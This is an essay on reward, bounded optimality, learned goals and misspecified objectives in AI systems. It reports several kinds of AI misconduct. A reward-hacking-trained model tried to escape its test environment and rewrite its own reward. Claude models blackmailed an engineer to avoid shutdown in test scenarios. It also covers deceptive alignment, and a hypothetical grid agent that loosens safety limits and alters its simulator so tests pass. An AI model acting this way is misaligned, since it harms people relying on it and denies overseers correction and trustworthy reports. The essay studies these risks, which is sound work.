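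Researchers now apply these ideas to AI agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes judging an agent's decisions by the information, time and resources it had when it made them. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures wasted effort by dividing the effort an agent puts into a task by the minimum the task needed. By that standard, it is irrational for an agent to rule out every conceivable risk before starting a trivial task.

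Psychologists have also applied bounded optimality to people. *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) explains mental processes as the best use of limited mental resources, and Griffiths, in *Humans*, connects this approach to Russell's definition. For example, people who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes effort, stopping early may be the best policy. But a psychologist who can choose the limits freely could make almost any mistake look optimal. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, suggests that such models are better used to discover unknown limits. When people depart systematically from the supposed optimum, the mismatch can reveal a limit that researchers can build into the next model.

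### Where the objective is

AIXI's definition is an expected-value calculation, but a bounded-optimal program, like the three-line vacuum program, need not contain one. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function defines the designer's problem, and the program may or may not include a copy of it.

The mail sorter has no copy of its utility function. Its designers give a correctly sorted letter a utility of 1 and a misdirected one 0, and use these numbers to choose the networks and their order. The finished program just runs the networks from least to most accurate and acts on the latest answer. The seller's rule is even simpler, because it contains only the number 80, though someone had to average over possible offers to arrive at that price in dollars.

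If offers fall to between $0 and $50, the seller's rule rejects every offer and she pays $2 each time, forever. A program that contained her utility function and tracked the market would lower its threshold to about $36. So in varied environments, the best program for a sufficiently powerful machine may well compute expected values. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't settle whether it does, because that depends on the machine and the environments.

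*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, with a limited failure rate, must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But these agents receive each goal as an input, so the result is not evidence that capable agents have a fixed utility function.

### Can anyone find the best program?

Bounded optimality may only move the impossible calculation from the machine to its designer. Hutter's computable version of AIXI shows how large such a calculation can be. In each cycle, it runs up to 2ˡ programs, each limited to l bits in length and t steps of running time, and follows the one with the highest justified estimate of expected reward. With a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, that is around 10³⁰ programs. At a billion billion steps per second, running each for a single step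 would take about 40,000 years.

Unlike a machine in the middle of a chess game, a designer can search before the clock starts, and she needs to do it only once for all the decisions the program will ever make. She can also exploit the structure of the problem. The mail sorter's 40 networks allow about a trillion sequences even if each sequence must run from the least to the most accurate network, but Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best one in roughly a million steps. They also prove that a designer can learn the procedures from experience and still come close to the best program. If each learned procedure is probably within 0.02 of the best of its kind, and each estimate of quality is probably within 0.01 of the true value, the resulting program is probably within 0.04 of the optimum.

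These results answer the objection for simple machines. They cover only sequences of ready-made procedures, not every program a computer could run, and Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in larger spaces of programs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a search for a better program is certain to finish if one limits the number of candidates and the time spent on each. This guarantees an improvement only if one of the candidates is better, and the result does not apply to programs outside that set.

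So the objection is a problem for finding a bounded-optimal program, but not for defining one. Such a program exists for a real machine, even if nobody can identify it, whereas no program on a real machine is perfectly rational. Anyone who predicts that a future AI system will behave like the best program for its hardware also needs a reason to think that engineers, or a training process, will come close to finding that program. Training can also give a system a goal that differs from the objective its designers trained it on.

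## Reward as a definition of the goal and as a training signal

When people talk about the goal of a trained system, they may mean any of four things. Suppose a company trains a program to write software:

- What the designers want is software that does what its users need.
- The objective they specify is that the software pass a set of automatic tests.
- The training signal is the scores that the program in fact received for its attempts, including any from tests with bugs in them.
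- The learned goal is what the finished program pursues, if it pursues anything.

Any two of these can differ. Users may need something that nobody thought to test, and a faulty test can give full marks to a wrong answer. In a review that began in April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found broken tasks, wrong settings, exploitable scoring and similar problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Even when every score is right, the program may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores during training.

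"Reward" is an especially confusing word because people use it for both the definition of the goal and the signal that changes the program. The same problem arises in theories of how people and animals act. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward. It should be simple enough to correspond to an innate signal that drives learning, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, a sweet taste can train habits but is unlikely to be what a person wants out of life.

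### The reinforcement learning setup

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the reward and the probability of each new state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, discounted by γ at each step.

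Suppose a robot in a hallway gets a reward of 6 on its first step if it goes left, or 10 on its third step if it goes right. Either reward ends the run. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going right is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, which is more than 6, so the robot should go right.

Value iteration finds the answer by working backward. It gives each position a value equal to the highest available total of the next reward plus γ times the next position's value. If γ is 0.9, the position just before the reward of 10 gets a value of 10, the one before that gets 9, and the start gets 8.1. Mathematicians have proved that this method finds the best policy if it keeps updating the value of every state.

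In a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then apply reinforcement learning.

### Rewards from human comparisons and automatic tests

Few people could write a formula for a helpful answer, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict such comparisons. This requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on how good the options are. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption is that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × EU(c)). If β is 0, people choose at random, and as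 β grows, they pick the best option more and more reliably. With β at 1 and two answers, A and B, this becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the comparisons. They then use the network's score as the reward for training the language model.

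Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B. The formula fits if A scores about 0.69 more than B. If two-thirds also prefer B to C, then A must score about 1.39 more than C, and the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C.

That prediction can be badly wrong. If three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores fits the group. The closest fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

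The formula also treats people's mistakes as random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many mistakes are systematic, as when Tversky and Kahneman got people to change their choices by rewording the same options. It is also impossible to tell what people want from their choices alone. Someone who reliably picks what she likes can make the same choices as someone with the opposite preferences who reliably picks what she dislikes, because reversing the signs of both β and the scores leaves the formula unchanged.

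For coding and mathematics, developers increasingly train models without human judges. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, in which a model works through an endless series of automatically graded tasks. A program might earn a reward of 1 if it passes every unit test (a short check that a piece of code gives the right output) and 0 otherwise. But a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task, a form of reward hacking that the security company Gray Swan warns about in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

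Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared three OpenAI models that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, with error scores of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. On an index of general capability, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's explanation that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score.

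### Can a reward define any goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. On this reading, reward defines the goal. AIXI is the purest example, since its formula maximizes the reward it will receive.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further and argued that maximizing reward in a rich environment could produce most of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximizes its food has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. On this view, nobody needs to design perception, memory and social skill separately. A perfect maximizer in the squirrel's position would almost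 certainly have these abilities, but it is much less clear whether a practical learning method would develop them from reward alone. Today's language models acquire much of their knowledge from pretraining instead.

The reward hypothesis is precise enough to test mathematically. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be defined by giving a reward for each step. One example is the task of always going in the same direction, when any direction is acceptable.

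To see why, imagine a delivery cart that passes through two corridors and must keep to the same side, left or right, in both. L₁ and R₁ are the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ are the rewards in the second.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | yes | L₁ + L₂ |
| right, right | yes | R₁ + R₂ |
| left, right | no | L₁ + R₂ |
| right, left | no | R₁ + L₂ |

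The two acceptable totals add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designers choose. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies L₂ and R₂ by the same factor.

The designers can solve this by giving the cart a memory. If the state in the second corridor includes the side the cart used in the first, they can reward a match. But in general, a reward that depends on the whole past is hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows fast. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying step-by-step rewards.

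A language model's state contains the whole conversation, so a reward at the end can depend on whether the model contradicted itself. But no reward that scores each conversation separately can express a requirement for consistency across conversations. For example, developers might accept either side of a close question but want the model to take the same side with every user.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), found the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. The agent's preferences over possible histories must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, plus a fifth condition about time. In terms of utility, the fifth condition is that for any event t and any two futures A and B,

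u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is never negative and can differ from one event to another. So an event can change how much the choice between two futures matters, but it can't reverse which is better. The cart's task breaks this condition, because keeping left in the second corridor is better after keeping left in the first, and worse after keeping right.

Every dispute about the four axioms therefore applies to the reward hypothesis too. No reward function can represent the preferences of someone who has a preferential gap between a military career and the priesthood, or of someone who refuses to accept any chance of killing an innocent person. Even when a reward describes a goal exactly, it is an open question whether training with that reward produces a system that has the goal.

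### Reward as something that changes the program

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training a program with reward generally doesn't make reward the program's goal. He suggests that engineers think of reward as what shapes a program during training, not as a description of its goal.

The arithmetic of a simple training method makes his point easier to see. In a basic policy-gradient method, the program takes an action a in state s and receives a reward R. The method then changes each adjustable number θ in the program by

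Δθ = α × R × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

where α sets the size of the steps and the derivative gives the direction that makes action a more likely.

Suppose a robot either puts a can in the trash or leaves it on the floor. It throws the can away with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only adjustable number. θ starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot throws the can away, and its trainer presses a button that gives a reward of 1. The derivative of the log probability is 0.5, so with α at 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. The reward only scales the change in θ. After training, the trainer can remove the button and the robot will keep tidying up. Its program contains θ but no record of the reward, just as the mail sorter contained no copy of its utility function.

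A more complex program might come to pursue the reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A tidying robot of this kind would seize the button and ignore the trash. He doubts that training would usually produce one, because the computations that led to the robot's rewards were about trash, and training strengthened those computations. If the walls happened to be blue throughout training, few people would expect the robot to come to value blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason to expect it to value reward.

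One reply is that training selects for programs that get high reward, so it should eventually produce programs that seek it. But training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting trash away. Evolution selected for leaving many descendants, and it produced people who mostly care about other things. Another reply is that reinforcement learning has been proved to find the best policy. In value iteration, for example, a large reward affects the value of every position from which the agent can reach it, however distant. Turner answers that by this logic people would have to cross the world to try any drug that was rewarding enough. The proofs assume that the learner tries everything, which a robot could not do without soon destroying itself.

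These answers show that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of their environment, and he accepts that AIXI is a reward maximizer by construction. Even those policy-gradient methods could produce a program that plans for reward, if such planning earned high scores. Turner notes that broad training might encourage this. If the same training covers tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could help with both. He also wrote that he had not yet analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about graders, test suites and reward functions before it receives any reward.

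Anthropic has since deliberately trained a model in 80 of its own environments where it had seen reward hacking or judged it possible. ITmedia reports that in simulations the model then tried to break out of its isolated test environment, attack other computer systems and change its own reward function. The model hadn't behaved comparably before this training. Astral Codex Ten describes a model that Anthropic trained in this way, nicknamed Hacker Opus, as no worse than the ordinary version on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

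Trying to rewrite a reward function is close to what Turner said training wouldn't usually produce. But this model was trained in environments that rewarded beating the grader, so his account also predicts that it would learn to do that. The behavior depended on a visible grader, which suggests a habit tied to one kind of situation more than a single overriding desire for reward.

### Learned optimizers

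*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for programs that score well on the training objective. The program it finds may occasionally be an optimizer too, such as one that plans toward some end, and then there are two objectives to consider, the one used in training and the one inside the program.

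Hubinger and colleagues expected training on varied tasks to produce learned optimizers. For the seller in a changing market, a program that calculates each new price threshold may also be shorter than a list of thresholds for every market.

The objective inside such a program could match the training objective in every situation encountered during training and differ elsewhere. In the most worrying case, the program behaves well during training *because* its own objective is different. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The program's objective has to extend beyond the current round of training, and the program has to understand that training will alter it if it scores badly and expect that this threat will eventually end. It then has a reason to score well until the threat ends, since doing so avoids alteration.

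Researchers have found a modest kind of optimization inside trained networks. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites work showing that some networks learn to run an optimization procedure while processing a prompt, which helps them pick up a pattern from a few examples. Fitting a pattern is very different from having plans for the period after training.

### Goal misgeneralization and the CoinRun experiment

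A system can acquire the wrong goal without being an optimizer in this sense. Maier and colleagues argue that training practically never yields a system that fully satisfies its objective, and they divide the shortfall into three parts. The network may be unable to represent the ideal solution (approximation error), the training data may be an imperfect sample of the real world (estimation error), and training may stop before finding the best solution for that data (optimization error). Stopping early can improve performance on new data, so the optimization error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as at least zero. The total is still never negative and is almost always positive.

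However, a system can fall short of an objective without pursuing a different one. Of the three errors, the one caused by imperfect data most changes what the system aims at. Maier and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them and failed when the background changed.

Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed the same thing in an agent that acts, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Every training level was different, but the coin was always at the far right. The agent received a reward only for collecting the coin, and it learned to do so reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the monsters and obstacles, but it often ran past the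 coin to the right-hand end of the level.

In this case the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded it only for doing so. The agent still learned the wrong behavior, because getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned exactly the same rewards in training. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

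In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use. It had learned to treat keys as valuable in themselves, though they were useful only for opening chests.

The CoinRun agent may not have had a goal at all, since "run right and jump over things" might describe its behavior just as well. The experiment can't settle this, because it tested behavior and didn't look for a goal inside the network. But it shows that an agent can stay competent in a new situation while its competence serves an unintended end, which is far more concerning than an agent that breaks down when the coin moves.

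### How training shapes the goals of language models

A language model's training examples can also fit more than one goal, and the documents it was given earlier can determine which one it learns. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They gave two identical models different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. One model's documents explained the preferences as pro-American, and the other's explained them as being about affordability. The researchers then trained both models on the same statements of these preferences. Afterward, the first model favored pro-American policies, and the second preferred accessible products in fields as remote as art and fashion.

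Training on narrow examples can also change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Owain Evans and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general. It even suggested that a bored user try expired medications. Training another model to use nineteenth-century names for birds led it to express nineteenth-century opinions about women. Hacker Opus's bad habits, by contrast, mostly stayed within graded tasks. Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict how far the effects of narrow training will spread.

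In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to make good behavior generalize. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it further on different kinds of examples.

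| Further training | Amount of text | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| an AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| the same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| the same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| an AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

(A token is a word or piece of a word.)

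The AI makes the right choice in every example behind both the 15% and 3% results, but the more effective examples discuss the AI's ethics and values, while the others often just pass over the temptation. This fits Turner's view that it matters which thinking the training strengthens, not only which actions. Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written examples, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same situations in reinforcement learning.

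They also tried selecting examples with the reward model Anthropic was using at the time, and got results worse than 15%. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behavior in such situations.

The advice examples are the most informative because they differ so much from the test. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, while in the test the AI has to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model gave in 19% of the time. On a separate, broader audit, the model trained on advice did best, while training on near-copies of the test brought little improvement. A company that trained only on such copies could therefore improve its model's test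 results without fixing the cause of the bad behavior.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude originally misbehaved because nearly all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, so when it had to act on its own in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. Two findings support this. Claude behaved worse in the research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

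It is less certain that these methods change what a model pursues in general. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He adds that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to tell from what they write why they behaved well. Kaplan says that Anthropic's improving scores for misaligned behavior are also harder to interpret now that models more often recognize a test.

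Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. They write that developers would also need to make sure the rewards are consistent with the constitution.

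## Misspecified objectives and why stronger optimization makes them worse

The CoinRun agent went wrong even though its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted. The opposite case is a system that faithfully pursues the objective it was trained on, when that objective is wrong. A common argument in AI safety concludes that such a system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. It has three premises:

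- The objective leaves out some of what people care about.
- A machine that maximizes the objective will give up anything the objective leaves out, if doing so raises the score even slightly.
- A more capable machine finds more trades of this kind, and more extreme ones.

If all three are true, improving the machine without improving the objective eventually makes people worse off. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is a small example, since a machine too simple to find that strategy would have left the floor clean.

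### Midas, Wiener and Goodhart

In the Greek story, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food turned to gold too, and he starved. Midas had taken being able to eat for granted and left it out of his wish. Russell calls this kind of mistake the King Midas problem, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with the same story. In Ovid's version, Midas survives because a god lets him take the wish back.

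The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the point to machines in 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He warned that if people start a machine and can't step in before it finishes, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. But people who can interrupt a machine and correct its purpose can recover from some mistakes, as Midas does in Ovid.

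Economists have a related principle, Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can mean two different things. In the mild form, selecting for a high measure still helps, but by less than the measure suggests. Suppose an employer hires by test score, and a score is the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally and follow bell curves. People who score 20 points above average will, on average, have ability 10 points above average. The score overstates their ability, but hiring people with higher scores still gets better employees.

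The safety argument needs a stronger claim, that raising the measure eventually makes outcomes worse by the standard of the real goal. Maier and colleagues think this is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because milder outcomes require narrow conditions that the gap between an objective and its designers' intent is unlikely to meet. Their judgment depends on what causes the gap.

### How objectives go wrong

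An objective can be wrong even if it leaves nothing out. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, trace many errors to the designer's beliefs about the machine. They call a reward function misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in the actual environment fails to do something the designer expected. By this definition, an objective can rank mediocre outcomes in the wrong order without being misspecified, as long as all its optimal policies do what the designer expected.

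In the simplest example, a machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. Any reward she expects to produce the safe state will therefore produce the unsafe one, and she would reject a reward that worked because it would look wrong to her. Her wishes are simple and she could state them accurately, but she is mistaken about how the machine works.

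People also leave out precautions against things they think the machine can't do, such as a robot jumping onto a table. These omissions should become more common as machines improve, because there are more things that designers wrongly consider impossible.

An objective can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what happens when designers give a small reward for something that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. Suppose a machine earns 100 points for reaching the goal and then has to wait about 50 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 2 points per step. If the designers also give 5 points, a twentieth of the main reward, for each step spent at the halfway stage, a machine that maximizes its average reward will stay there forever and never reach the goal.

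This case resembles that of the agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open, except that here the designers wrote the error into the reward. Rewards based on human comparisons could easily contain the same error, since a person comparing two half-finished attempts is likely to prefer the one better placed to succeed.

### Four attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of what happens when an objective leaves something out. In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, getting more of one attribute means getting less of another. The objective includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

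"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because well-being is very hard to measure and diversity takes a lot of resources to measure.

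Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system treats the two attributes in each pair equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
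| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the designers gain as the score rises. After 20, the total value falls even though the score keeps rising. The last step raises the score by 1% and uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, whenever the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective doesn't mention is at its minimum. If one of them were any higher, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on something the objective does mention, and get a better score.

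A minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, and in the table the designers end up only a little worse off than they started. But a stronger theorem gives two conditions under which the machine eventually does at least as much harm as any level one picks. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each attribute matters less, relative to the resources it takes, the more of it there is. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever algorithm the machine uses.

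The theorem requires that the omitted attributes can fall low enough, which limits what it implies about existing systems. A recommendation system can make its content very repetitive, but it can't take away the food supply. The omitted attributes can fall further when the machine can affect more of the world, which is one reason to expect the problem to grow with capability.

The model also assumes that everything people want takes resources that the machine could use to raise its score, but in practice some of these things help the machine. A company that maximizes revenue needs customers who are alive and able to pay, so it has a reason to protect them even if its objective doesn't mention them. But the machine protects such things only as long as it needs them.

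### Corrections along the way

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. Any increase in the score is then a real improvement. But in the recommendation example the score couldn't increase, because the starting state already uses the whole budget, and the system can raise revenue and engagement together only by taking from diversity and well-being. It is also hard to forbid a machine from affecting many things that nobody has written down.

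Another remedy is to let people change the objective as they go. At any moment, it should contain the attributes on which extra resources would do the most good. At the start, spending a little more of the budget on revenue or engagement adds seven times as much value as spending the same amount on diversity or well-being, so the designers' objective is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, extra resources would do equal good on any of them, and the designers should stop the machine, with a total of 20.

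Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. Each objective then contains only two attributes, the one where resources do the most good and the one where they do the least, and the machine leaves the others unchanged. In the example, it first trades well-being for revenue until both are at 5, then diversity for engagement until both are at 5. It reaches the best possible state in these two steps, although each objective covers no more than half of what the designers care about.

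An incomplete objective can therefore be good enough if people keep revising it, but the proofs make demanding assumptions about both the people and the machine. The designers must know how much each attribute currently matters, including community well-being, which they left out because they couldn't measure it. If the machine can affect attributes its objective doesn't mention, it must not waste resources, since otherwise the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere when they try to change its objective.

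### How much information a safe objective needs

Perhaps designers could instead write an objective that needs no later correction. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information designers would have to give the machine to do this. In their model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The machine receives an approximate objective, fixed in advance, that scores outcomes rather than actions. It then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

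Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots that don't know what people want. The first runs an untrained neural network and knows nothing about its surroundings either. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They call the value people get in this case the contemporary value. The second robot is superintelligent, understands its surroundings perfectly, and maximizes an objective chosen at random. It would rearrange the world to score well on that objective, and the result would probably be worthless to people. They call the average value of this result the primordial value. They set a safety threshold somewhere between these two values and count any expected result below it as catastrophic. On this definition, only a competent machine can cause a catastrophe, because one that doesn't understand its surroundings can't bring about anything so bad.

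A hypothetical agent that maintains the software for a power grid illustrates the danger of a misspecified objective. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a huge blackout.

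Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here V is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The formula uses the p of the most attainable outcome.

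The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome when most are unsafe. The factor 1/p accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-ten chance of being attainable, the designer needs to list about ten safe ones, because any single one will probably be unattainable.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, q is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. The bracket is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33, so a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

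This is only about 0.3 megabytes, the size of a small photograph. The 3 million tokens of ethical advice that Anthropic used to train Claude Sonnet 4 take up roughly 12 megabytes as plain text, and developers train large models on far more text. Much of a training set contains no information about what its designers want, and having enough bits doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. Still, with these numbers the theorem gives no reason to think a safe objective is out of reach.

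The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how rare attainability is. Lowering q from 0.01 to one in a billion multiplies the answer by only six, while lowering attainability from one in a million to one in a trillion multiplies it by a million, to about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their software example, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

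### Whether the values of different outcomes are independent

Those enormous numbers depend on the theorem's assumption that the value of each outcome is an independent random draw. Under that assumption, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, so a designer who had explained that a blackout at 3:00 is bad would have to explain separately that a blackout at 3:01 is bad too. Real preferences aren't independent across outcomes. Almost every conceivable terabyte of records is meaningless noise, and a designer can exclude all of it with one short rule.

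Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalization. They sort outcomes into groups, where every outcome in a group has the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the probability that a capable agent could reach the most attainable group. They argue that this barely helps, because if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

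That is reasonable for a group of nearly identical records, but not for a broad group. An agent that couldn't produce one exact log file could still keep the power on in many slightly different ways. Suppose a group contains every outcome in which the grid works, nobody is hurt and people stay in charge. If a capable agent could reach one of these outcomes in nine environments out of ten, attainability is at least 0.9, and the minimum falls from millions of bits to fewer than three.

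However, the theorem applies only if every outcome in the group has the same value, and a group this broad surely contains some terrible outcomes that its description doesn't exclude. A maximizer would choose whichever outcome in the group scored highest, which could be one of the terrible ones. The theorems don't settle whether people's values divide the world into groups that are broad enough for a machine to reach and uniform enough for it to choose from freely. People who expect human values to be easier to learn will assume larger groups.

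The setup also excludes objectives that score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people, and objectives that people revise while the system is running. It excludes any objective that refers to what would have happened if the machine had done nothing, because that depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective produced by the AI industry's current methods, but they also point out that a system no longer explicitly optimizes its objective once training has ended. Applying the theorem to such a system requires the further claim that its learned goal is close to maximizing some score for outcomes.

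### Limited optimization can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how little information an objective contains, some objective of that size does better than no optimization, provided the machine pursues it with limited strength. The proof requires only that some of the harmless policies a machine might start with can turn out better than others.

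The machine starts from a random choice among these harmless policies, and a penalty limits how far it moves from that starting point. A number λ, the optimization pressure, sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty. The machine then picks each policy with probability proportional to e^(λ × score).

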